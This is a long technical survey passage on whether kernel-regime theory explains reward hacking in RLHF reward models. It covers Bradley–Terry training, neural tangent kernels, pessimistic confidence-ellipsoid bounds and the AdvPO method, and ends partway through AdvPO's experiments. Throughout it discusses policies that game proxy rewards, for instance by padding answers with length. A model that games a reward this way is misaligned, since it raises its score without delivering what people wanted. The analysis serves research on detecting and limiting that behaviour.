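# Do kernel-regime guarantees tell us anything about reward hacking in reward models that learn features?

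## What are reward models, reward hacking and the kernel regime?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another model. Developers train it on human judgements so that its scores reflect what people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

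Much of the mathematics about reward hacking treats the reward as a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. A neural network fits that description exactly only in a limiting case called the kernel regime, where training hardly changes the features the network computes from its input. Outside that regime, the features change to fit the data, which is called feature learning. The theorems' relevance to a working reward model depends on how far the model is from the kernel regime and whether that distance affects hacking. The question concerns only learned reward models. Language models also game hand-written rewards, such as unit tests for code, but unit tests have no features to learn.

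### From preferences to a score

Developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and put in its place a head with a single output. A prompt x and a response y go in together, the network turns them into a long list of numbers φ(x, y), and the head takes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = v · φ(x, y)

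The vector v holds the head's weights. The list φ(x, y) is the last-layer embedding, typically the network's internal state at the final token of the response. Its entries are the reward model's features. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the embedding's length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Some directions in this space correspond to properties people can name. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a direction for length by subtracting the average embedding of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct ones. When they removed each embedding's component along that direction before it reached the head, length affected the scores much less. They found no single direction that worked this way for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless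 of the facts.

The training data consist of comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. The question was who the president of South Africa is; one model had answered "Jacob Zuma", and another had named Cyril Ramaphosa in a longer reply which warned that such facts change. The annotator preferred the reply about Ramaphosa. To turn choices of this kind into a score, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

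P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of one means that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of three means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

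The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, and the data cannot determine the scores' overall level. The South African example shows a more troublesome ambiguity. The preferred reply was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged, and the comparison does not show which of these properties led to the choice. Many reward functions explain the same preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a larger sample does not by itself remove the problem.

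If the embedding φ stayed fixed and only the head learned, the score gap would be v · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)], and fitting v would be ordinary logistic regression on differences between embeddings. Statisticians understand that problem well, including how to put error bars on the estimate. In practice, as Liu and colleagues note, developers train the network end to end, so the loss that adjusts v also adjusts the weights that produce φ, and φ may change.

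### From a score to a policy

The model that writes the responses is the policy, written π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Policy optimization starts from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model after it has learned to imitate human-written demonstrations. The objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the reference:

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

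The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β, often called the temperature, sets the price of moving. For each prompt the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for a single prompt: it equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference policy. No response appears out of nowhere; each keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

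Suppose the reference policy answers a question briefly 90% of the time and at length 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the long answer one point higher. Whether or not the long answer deserves the extra point, the tilt raises its share to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5 and 94% with β = 0.2.

The size of the gap does affect the policy, and here the preference data give less protection than one might expect. Multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. Lamparth and colleagues stress this because developers commonly judge reward models by ranking accuracy. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps on its own sampled responses, only approximate the tilt,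 while theory mostly works with the exact formula.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The learned score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the score that represents what people want. Nobody observes it directly, so experiments need a substitute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap and connect it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, strong optimization pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for cases in which the gold reward falls. The wider usage covers any case where the proxy rises but the gold reward doesn't, including wasted optimization that does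 no harm. Overoptimization is a specific measured pattern in which the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

Long answers are the best-studied case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open-ended questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The team then grouped responses into 20-token length buckets and measured how much the reward improved within each bucket. Improvement within buckets accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, and the rest came from moving to longer buckets. The within-bucket share was 53% on technical questions from StackExchange and 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues. The 2% figure is fragile because the old and new WebGPT responses hardly overlapped in length, but the share was still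 only 15% in a second run with a stronger KL penalty.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without the reward model, using a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In simulated preference tests on WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models and may have favoured length, though longer answers can also be more informative. The experiments therefore establish that the proxy reward rose almost entirely through length on WebGPT, but they are weaker evidence about what happened to the gold reward.

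Efforts to remove the preference for length have had mixed results. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. An older one still favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, favoured short answers and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. Length, confidence and correctness overlap in the data, so correcting for one changes how much weight optimization puts on the others. A theory of reward hacking therefore has to account for many features and the correlations between them.

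### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function K(z, z′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors. A kernel method predicts the value at a new input from its similarity to each training input. This is equivalent to linear regression on fixed features, so training changes only the weight on each feature.

Neural networks look quite different, because their output depends on their weights in a complicated way. Near any given setting of the weights, however, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a simple approximation. Write f(z; θ) for the output on input z with weights θ, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of training:

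f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side may be a very crooked function of the input z, but it is linear in the weights. The gradient ∇f(z; θ₀), with one entry for every weight in the network, plays the part of a feature vector. Its inner product gives a kernel,

K(z, z′) = ∇f(z; θ₀) · ∇f(z′; θ₀)

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced and named. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) has a direct meaning in training: it tells how far a gradient step on one example moves the output on another. In a reward model, where z stands for a prompt together with a response, a small step on one comparison under the Bradley–Terry loss changes the score of any other z by

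step size × (1 − σ(gap)) × [ K(z, z⁺) − K(z, z⁻) ]

Training on a comparison raises the scores of responses similar to the preferred one and lowers the scores of responses similar to the rejected one. These changes shrink as the network predicts the choice more confidently. If long responses have similar gradients, training the network to prefer one of them raises the scores of the others too.

The NTK is the sum of two parts, one of which is the inner product of two inputs' last-layer embeddings. This part comes from the head's weights v, because the gradient of r = v · φ with respect to v is φ. The other part comes from the weights below the head. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives the same split for two-layer linear networks, with one term comparing the hidden representations of two inputs and the other comparing the raw inputs, weighted by the output layer. If developers froze everything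 except the head, only the embedding part would remain. Theorems about rewards that are linear in a known embedding apply to that case, whereas theorems about the full NTK allow every weight to move a little.

Jacot and colleagues proved that for a fully connected network with random initial weights, the NTK approaches a definite limit as the layers grow wider, and in this limit it stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many units that together they change the output enough to fit the data.

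Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state the kernel regime as two conditions that apply from any starting point, including pretrained weights:

1. Linearization: at each training step, the first-order expansion accounts for the change in the output.
2. Fixed features: the gradient ∇f at every later step is approximately what it was before training.

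A smooth network satisfies linearization in this step-by-step sense whenever the steps are small enough. The requirement that features stay fixed is stricter. It allows the separate steps to add up to a single linear model with a single kernel, and feature learning violates it.

### What decides whether features move

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens. Let the input x be a single number, and let the network have m hidden units, where unit j computes aⱼx and passes it on with weight bⱼ:

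f(x) = α · (b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x + … + bₘaₘx)

The factor α sets the scale of the output. Every aⱼ and bⱼ starts at +1 or −1, with signs chosen so that the products cancel and the output begins at zero. One gradient step then raises the output at x = 1 from 0 to 1. The output has a slope of size α in each of the 2m weights, so each weight moves by the same amount δ and the output rises by 2mαδ. This rise must equal 1, so δ = 1/(2mα). The hidden units are the network's features, and each changes by the fraction δ, while the NTK grows by the fraction δ².

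| Output factor α | Hidden units m | Change in each feature | Change in the NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 100 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1/√m | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| 1/m | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 1/m | 10,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |

Widening the network freezes its features when α = 1/√m, but when α = 1/m the features move by half their size however wide the network is. The network in the last row has only 100 units, but its features move as little as those of the 10,000-unit network because its output is scaled up. A tiny change in the weights then produces a large change in the output, so the weights don't have to move far.

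In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when a network and its linearization follow nearly the same path until training stops. They show more generally that almost any smooth model trains this way if its output starts near zero and its scale is large enough. For a two-layer network with width m and output scale α, the condition is that m × α grows without limit as m does, which holds for α = 1/√m and fails for α = 1/m. So large width leads to the kernel regime only with a suitable choice of scale. "Lazy training" and "kernel regime" are now near-synonyms, and "rich training" is a common name for the alternative.

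Lazy training lowers accuracy, at least on images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues found that a widened VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of test images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after lazy training. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Older linear methods with fixed features scored between 82% and 84%, also well above the lazy networks. Optimization trouble explains part of the shortfall, because the lazy networks fitted no more than 61% of their own training images. A linearized network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4% elsewhere, which is still far below normal training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) gives a cleaner contrast on a task in which the network must decide whether two inputs are the same or different. The rich network learns a representation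 of sameness, but the lazy one cannot and instead relies on statistical associations that take far more training data.

In real networks, which have finite width, behaviour changes smoothly between the kernel regime and feature learning. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that requiring training to be stable and effective in every layer leaves one free parameter, r, which lies between 0 and ½. If n is the width, the change in the hidden representation grows as nʳ, while the representation itself has size √n. The curvature term that the Taylor expansion leaves out then scales as n²ʳ⁻¹. This term vanishes at large width for every r below ½, but at r = ½ it remains and the network learns features at any width. Where a reward model falls on this scale has to be measured, because it starts from pretrained weights and the infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues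 assumes random ones.

### Three things that "the features shift" can mean

Discussions of reward hacking often run together three events, and the kernel regime bears on them differently.

As a reward model is trained on preference data, its weights change, and its embedding of the same response can change with them. This change in embeddings is feature learning in the strict sense, and it hardly occurs in the kernel regime.

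The reward model's weights stay frozen during policy optimization, so a given response gets the same embedding and score throughout the run. But as the policy shifts towards high scores, it writes responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and these land in other parts of the embedding space and activate other features. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the responses on which developers test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the optimized policy writes. They measure how much a reward relies on a feature such as length by the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit to the scores. This coefficient depends on both the reward model and the set of responses, so the same frozen model can show no reliance on length when tested on the audit responses and strong reliance when tested on the policy's responses.

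Finally, developers may collect fresh judgements on the policy's responses and use them to retrain the reward model. This changes the reward model's weights again and may change the embedding of every response, old or new. Wang and colleagues describe how the policy and reward model can adapt to each other over repeated rounds, sometimes developing shared blind spots that neither corrects.

The standard pipeline trains the reward model first and freezes it while optimizing the policy, so only the distribution of responses changes during policy optimization. A reward model whose training was perfectly lazy would be just as exposed to that change as one that learned rich features. However much its features moved during training, a frozen reward model with a linear head is exactly linear in its final embedding. Feature learning matters earlier, because it determines what that embedding contains.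 The same comparisons train both the features and the head's weights, and nothing guarantees that the gold reward is linear in those features.

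## What does theory guarantee when a reward model's features are fixed?

If developers freeze the embedding φ and train only the head, and the gold reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, then a formula bounds how wrong the learned reward can be on any response. The error can be large only when the response differs from others in ways that the responses compared in training rarely differed. Reward hacking therefore occurs in the feature directions that the data cover poorly, and a policy that avoids those directions can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

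Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved the standard version of this result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They take φ from a pretrained language model and estimate only the head's weights.

### From comparisons to a confidence ellipsoid

Let v\* be the true weights and v̂ the estimate that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over n comparisons. There are p features. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of one response minus the features of the other, and collect these differences in a data matrix:

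M = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ

For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the sum of the squared differences between the compared responses along u. It is large if annotators often chose between responses that differed in that direction. The proof that v̂ is close to v\* has three steps.

1. The loss curves upwards around v\*. Its matrix of second derivatives is the sum of σ′(v · dᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is ¼ when two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the gap grows. If no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector is longer than B, then no gap exceeds 2LB, and the slope is at least γ = 1/(2 + e²ᴸᴮ + e⁻²ᴸᴮ). Writing Δ = v̂ − v\* and g for the gradient at v\*, this gives loss(v̂) ≥ loss(v\*) + g · Δ + ½γ ΔᵀMΔ.

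2. The estimate minimises the loss, so loss(v̂) ≤ loss(v\*), and therefore ½γ ΔᵀMΔ ≤ −g · Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right-hand side is at most √(gᵀM⁻¹g) × √(ΔᵀMΔ). Dividing through leaves √(ΔᵀMΔ) ≤ (2/γ) √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

3. At the true weights the gradient consists only of annotator noise. Each comparison contributes dᵢ times the difference between the actual choice and its probability. This difference averages zero and has variance at most ¼, so the average of gᵀM⁻¹g is at most a quarter of the sum of dᵢᵀM⁻¹dᵢ. That sum equals p exactly, however many comparisons there are. A standard concentration inequality turns the average into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

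Together the steps yield

(v̂ − v\*)ᵀ M (v̂ − v\*) ≤ R², with R = C · √(p + log(1/δ)) / γ

where C is a constant. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on v̂, narrow in the directions that comparisons often varied and long in the others. More data leave R unchanged and shrink the ellipsoid by enlarging M. If some direction never varied, M has no inverse; Zhu and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix, at the price of an extra term in the radius. They also cover annotators who rank K responses at once. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models, still gives an estimate that converges, although fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with large samples.

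### The error on a new response

Since comparisons reveal only gaps between scores, let e be the features of a new response minus those of some baseline response. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, to M^½(v̂ − v\*) and M^−½e, bounds the error in its score:

| v̂ · e − v\* · e | ≤ R √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The error bound for a response depends on the baseline it is measured from. Zhu and colleagues consider two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their features differ by (0, 1), so comparisons between them give no information about the first feature, and the error bound for (1, 1) on its own is infinite. With (1, 0) as the baseline, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), which the data cover well. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

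Consider a reward model with two features, quality and length. Annotators made 100 comparisons between equally long responses that differed by one unit of quality, and one comparison between equally good responses that differed by one unit of length. Then M = diag(100, 1). For simplicity, let R = 1; a realistic R would be larger and would scale every uncertainty by the same factor. The quality weight is then known to within 0.1 and the length weight to within 1. Suppose the estimated weights are (1, 0.3) and the true weights are (1, −0.2), which lie inside the ellipsoid. People slightly dislike length in this example, but the annotator in the one length comparison preferred the longer response.

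| Policy's features (quality, length) | Estimated reward | Uncertainty √(eᵀM⁻¹e) | Estimate minus uncertainty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| (1, 5) | 2.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 |

A policy that starts at (1, 0) and maximises the estimated reward moves to (1, 5). The estimated reward rises from 1.0 to 2.5 while the true reward falls from 1.0 to 0. Another 9,900 comparisons about quality would leave the uncertainty at (1, 5) at about 5.0. A single comparison between (1, 5) and (1, 0) would instead raise the length entry of M from 1 to 26 and cut the uncertainty to 0.99.

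A feature's effect can remain uncertain even if the feature varies a lot in the data, because it may vary together with another feature. Suppose that in 100 comparisons one response was both better and longer, with difference (1, 1), and in one comparison it was better and shorter, with difference (1, −1). M then has 101 in both diagonal entries and 99 off the diagonal. The uncertainty is 0.1 for a response that is better and longer, but 0.5 for one that is longer without being better, which is five times what we would calculate from the diagonal entry for length alone. For a response that is one unit better and five units longer, it is 2.0. The theory uses this uncertainty to represent the ambiguity in the South African example, where the preferred answer was both correct and long.

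### Why maximum likelihood can fail where pessimism succeeds

A policy's average reward depends on its average features, so the error bound applies to whole policies too. Write J(π) for the true average reward of a policy. Its pessimistic counterpart is the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to it:

Ĵ(π) = v̂ · e(π) − R √( e(π)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(π) )

Let π_p be the policy that maximises Ĵ, and let π_b be any benchmark policy, such as the best one. The regret J(π_b) − J(π_p) is the sum of these differences:

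- J(π_b) − Ĵ(π_b), the amount by which pessimism undervalues the benchmark. It is at most 2R √(e_bᵀM⁻¹e_b), where e_b stands for the benchmark's average features.
- Ĵ(π_b) − Ĵ(π_p), which is at most zero because π_p maximises Ĵ.
- Ĵ(π_p) − J(π_p), which is at most zero because Ĵ never exceeds the true reward when the true weights lie in the ellipsoid.

So the regret is at most 2R √(e_bᵀM⁻¹e_b), which depends on how well the data cover the benchmark and not on which policy optimization finds. For a policy that maximises the plain estimate v̂ · e, the same argument gives a bound of R √(e_bᵀM⁻¹e_b) + R √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is now the feature vector of the policy that optimization found. Nothing keeps the second term small, and optimization tends to make it large because it favours poorly covered directions whose estimated weights happen to be too high.

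Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses and no prompt to prove that the difference is real. The features are (1, 1, 0) for response A, (1, 0, 0) for B, (0, 0, 0) for C and (0, 1, 0) for D. With true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9), the rewards are −0.9 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Although C is better, the annotator picks B with probability 0.27. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the weight on the first feature positive, because no other comparison depends on that weight, and the resulting policy chooses A or B, which earns at least one unit less reward than D. The expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, since more comparisons between A and B can't correct the mistake.

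The pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as 1/√n on the same data. The data cover response D well even though it never appeared in a comparison, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and annotators compared A with B nearly every time. The guarantee therefore extends to responses nobody has judged, but only because the features are known. A simulation of this example used 10 to 500 comparisons and repeated each size 100 times. The estimated weights converged in the norm that defines the ellipsoid, but only the pessimistic policy's regret shrank towards zero.

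No method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case. Let Λ be an upper bound on the benchmark's uncertainty, computed with M/n in place of M. Zhu and colleagues show that for any method, there are problems on which its regret is at least of order Λ√(p/n). Pessimism achieves the same order when γ is treated as a constant. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and 100,000 comparisons, √(p/n) is about 0.2, and the bound is this number multiplied by Λ and a constant.

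### Is a KL penalty a form of pessimism?

Developers rarely compute the ellipsoid and use the KL penalty instead. Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as a rationale for this penalty, since a policy that stays close to the original one should stay within the data's coverage. But the KL penalty can be small where the uncertainty is large. Suppose the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often, and annotators compared only answers of similar length. Switching to only long answers then gives a KL divergence of just log 2, or about 0.69, while the uncertainty about how length affects reward is very large. The KL penalty approximates pessimism well only if the comparisons vary in the same ways as the reference policy's responses.

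The KL penalty does reduce the number of samples needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that, with the penalty, about 1/ε samples are enough to come within ε of the best policy, provided the data cover that policy. A rate of 1/√n would instead require about 1/ε² samples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples rather than 100. The exponential tilt explains the gain. A policy π̂ tilted by a slightly wrong reward loses β × KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) relative to the correctly tilted policy π\*. For small errors, this loss is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by 2β, so a reward error of order 1/√n produces a loss of order 1/n. But this loss is measured in the penalised objective, which subtracts the KL term from the reward. The gold reward on its own can still fall in proportion to the error, and a small β magnifies both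 losses.

### What the assumptions do

The pessimistic guarantee requires that the features are known in advance, the true reward is linear in them (realizability), the feature and weight vectors have bounded length, and the comparisons cover the benchmark policy.

The third step of the proof relies on knowing the features in advance. The noise averages out in that step because it multiplies a vector dᵢ that does not depend on the annotators' choices. When the same choices also train φ, dᵢ depends on the noise, and an M computed from the final embeddings can understate the error. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct a valid bound for features that change slowly. Developers could repair this step by training φ on half the comparisons, freezing it, and fitting the head on the other half. The gold reward would still have to be linear in the learned φ.

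Without realizability, the confidence ellipsoid can shrink around the wrong answer. Suppose people value length up to a point, so that a response of length ℓ is worth ℓ − ℓ²/4, which peaks at ℓ = 2. Annotators compare responses of length 0 and length 1 ten thousand times. A linear model learns a slope of 0.75 and predicts a value of 3.75 at length 5, with an uncertainty of 0.05 if R = 1. The true value is −1.25. Pessimism doesn't correct this error, because the data cover length well as measured by √(eᵀM⁻¹e). Coverage in this theory means coverage of directions in feature space, so going from length 1 to length 5 increases the uncertainty only fivefold. Realizability also requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold, so annotators who disagree systematically violate it even if each of them has a linear reward.

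The bound on lengths keeps γ above zero. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, point out that if scores range from −5 to 5, then 1/γ exceeds 22,028. At a gap of 10, the better response loses only about one in 22,000 comparisons, so choices between such responses hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 9. Taken literally, the formula for R then requires almost 500 million times as many comparisons to reach a given accuracy as it would with γ = 1. This is a worst case, and most real comparisons have smaller gaps. With no limit on the weights, though, γ can be zero and there is no bound. In the four-response example, only the limit B keeps the weight from growing to infinity after the unlucky comparison.

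If coverage fails, the regret bound becomes too large to be useful. Pessimism still guarantees that the policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score, but that score may be low. Researchers disagree about how often coverage fails in practice. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a low-dimensional surface, so the data would need to cover only that surface. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that high-dimensional embeddings rarely meet the coverage conditions needed to estimate the weights accurately.

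### From training prompts to new prompts

Li and colleagues keep the linear reward but study how well a policy optimised on n prompts does on prompts it has not seen. They assume the true reward is available for every response and consider policies that are exponential tilts of the reference policy in the fixed features φ.

If annotators make no errors and responses to the prompts vary in every feature direction, enough prompts identify the true weights exactly. This is because the gradient of the training objective equals the features' covariance matrix times the error in the weights, so when the matrix is invertible, the gradient is zero only if the error is zero. The main theorem makes a weaker assumption, that every feature vector lies in the space spanned by the variation seen in training, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The gap to the best policy then shrinks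 as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of features p does not appear in the bound.

However, poor coverage makes the constant larger. The constant grows with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the product of the smallest positive eigenvalues of two closely related covariance matrices. If both matrices are diag(1, 0.01), this ratio is 10,000, compared with 1 for diag(1, 1). The leading term scales with the square root of the ratio, so it is 100 times larger. The results for practical algorithms are also loose. To match the 1/√n rate, the theorems require n² steps of gradient ascent, or n⁴ if each step uses a single prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features still showed the predicted 1/√n trend.

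Because the true reward is available throughout, the theorem cannot bound the damage from a wrong proxy. But if the proxy replaces the true reward, realizability holds automatically, because a frozen reward model is linear in its own embedding. Given the coverage condition, a tilted policy that earns proxy reward on the training prompts by writing at length will then earn it the same way on new prompts, so good generalization spreads a hack as readily as good behaviour. Li and colleagues make a similar point about social biases in training data. They also warn that applying their bounds where preferences are not linear could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

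### Kernels and learners that choose their own comparisons

The formulas above need only inner products between feature vectors, so a kernel can replace the features, even when there are infinitely many of them. Most kernel results concern dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins and tries to find the best. Bayesian optimization from preferences is the same problem with a kernel model of the unknown reward. For two pairs of options, (a, a′) and (b, b′), Kayal and colleagues use the "dueling" kernel

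k(a, b) + k(a′, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(a′, b)

which is the inner product of two feature differences. The resulting uncertainty is the kernel form of √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with a small multiple of the identity added to M.

Unlike a pessimistic policy, such a learner seeks out pairs it is unsure about, because an annotator will judge them and the judgement will enlarge M where M is small. Exploring (1, 5) is sensible if someone then checks the result, but a policy optimised against a frozen reward model receives no such correction.

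When there are infinitely many features, their number no longer measures difficulty, so the bounds use the maximum information gain Γ(T), the most that T observations can reveal about the reward. Kayal and colleagues prove that total regret over T comparisons grows as √(Γ(T)·T), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Pásztor and colleagues grew as Γ(T)·√T and included a factor of 1/γ², where 1/γ is a large constant. Replacing Γ(T) with its square root makes little difference for very smooth kernels, but for neural tangent kernels Γ(T) can grow faster than √T. The earlier bound then allows regret to grow in proportion to T, so it doesn't guarantee learning. Kayal and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds, comparing the most uncertain pairs and discarding options that are unlikely to be best. The remaining options have similar rewards, so later comparisons fall where the sigmoid is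 steep and choices are informative. As a result, finding a good option takes about as many preferences as it would numerical scores.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) goes beyond kernels to general classes of reward functions. The large constant appears only in a lower-order term of its regret bound. The paper still assumes that the class contains the true reward and that the learner knows the class from the start. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) keeps the original formula and uses a neural network's gradients as the features.

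## How are these guarantees extended to neural reward models?

Researchers usually assume that the network is so wide that it behaves like a linear model. In this kernel regime, the output is linear in the network's gradients, so the confidence ellipsoid carries over with gradients in place of features known in advance. Last-layer embeddings can be used instead of gradients and take less computation. The resulting theorems require networks far wider than anyone trains. Developers can still compute the same formulas for an ordinary reward model, and penalties based on them have reduced overoptimization in experiments. These results support the penalties only as heuristics, because the networks did not meet the theorems' conditions.

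### An error bound from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, give the clearest example. Their method, AdvPO, works with any reward model that has a linear head. Their theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its NTK matrix is positive definite, which means that the linearized network can reproduce any list of rewards on a finite set of responses. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the gold reward r\* and the learned reward r̂ then satisfies

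| r\*(x, y) − r̂(x, y) | ≤ b √( φᵀA⁻¹φ ) + constant

Here φ is the embedding of the prompt and response, and b grows as δ shrinks. The matrix A is the sum of φφᵀ over every chosen and rejected response in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

The proof splits the gold reward into two parts:

r\*(x, y) = v\* · φ(x, y) + v₀ · ∇φ(x, y; w₀)(w\* − w₀)

Here w₀ and w\* are the initial and ideal weights below the head, and v₀ is the initial head. The ellipsoid argument for fixed features bounds the error in the first part. The second part is the remainder that the final embedding does not express, and bounding its size gives the constant. This split comes from a theorem in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) about bandits in which the learner observes scores instead of preferences.

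### Optimizing against the worst plausible head

AdvPO trains the policy against the least favourable head in the ellipsoid. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as answers that annotators approved. A head v then gives the policy an average advantage of v · g over the references, and AdvPO maximises

(minimum of v · g over all v in the ellipsoid) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

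The minimum is the pessimistic score from the fixed-feature theory, v̂ · g − b √(gᵀA⁻¹g), with the reference responses as the baseline. The head that attains it is

v = v̂ − b A⁻¹g / √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

PPO can optimise the pessimistic score directly by scoring each response with the worst-case head, which changes as g changes.

In the earlier example, the features are quality and length, the matrix is diag(100, 1), and the estimated weights are (1, 0.3). With b = 1, if the policy's answers are as good as the references but five units longer, then g = (0, 5) and the worst-case head is (1, −0.7). Length now lowers the score, while quality counts as much as before. If the answers were shorter than the references instead, the weight on length would rise to 1.3. AdvPO therefore keeps length near the reference level and lets the policy improve quality.

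Earlier methods subtracted a separate penalty from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative, because the uncertainty of an average is never larger than the average uncertainty. If half the policy's answers are five units longer than the references and half are five units shorter, the average difference g is zero and so is AdvPO's penalty, whereas a penalty on each response would average 5. The smaller penalty is justified if the reward model's errors are linear in length, because they then cancel, but the errors add up if the model overrates both very long and very short answers.

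### How well AdvPO worked

Zhang and colleagues first trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated gold standard. They used it to relabel the preference data, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA proxy on the result. The data came from Anthropic HH, a set of 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. The proxy agreed with 69% of held-out labels on HH and 76% on TL;DR. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimization.

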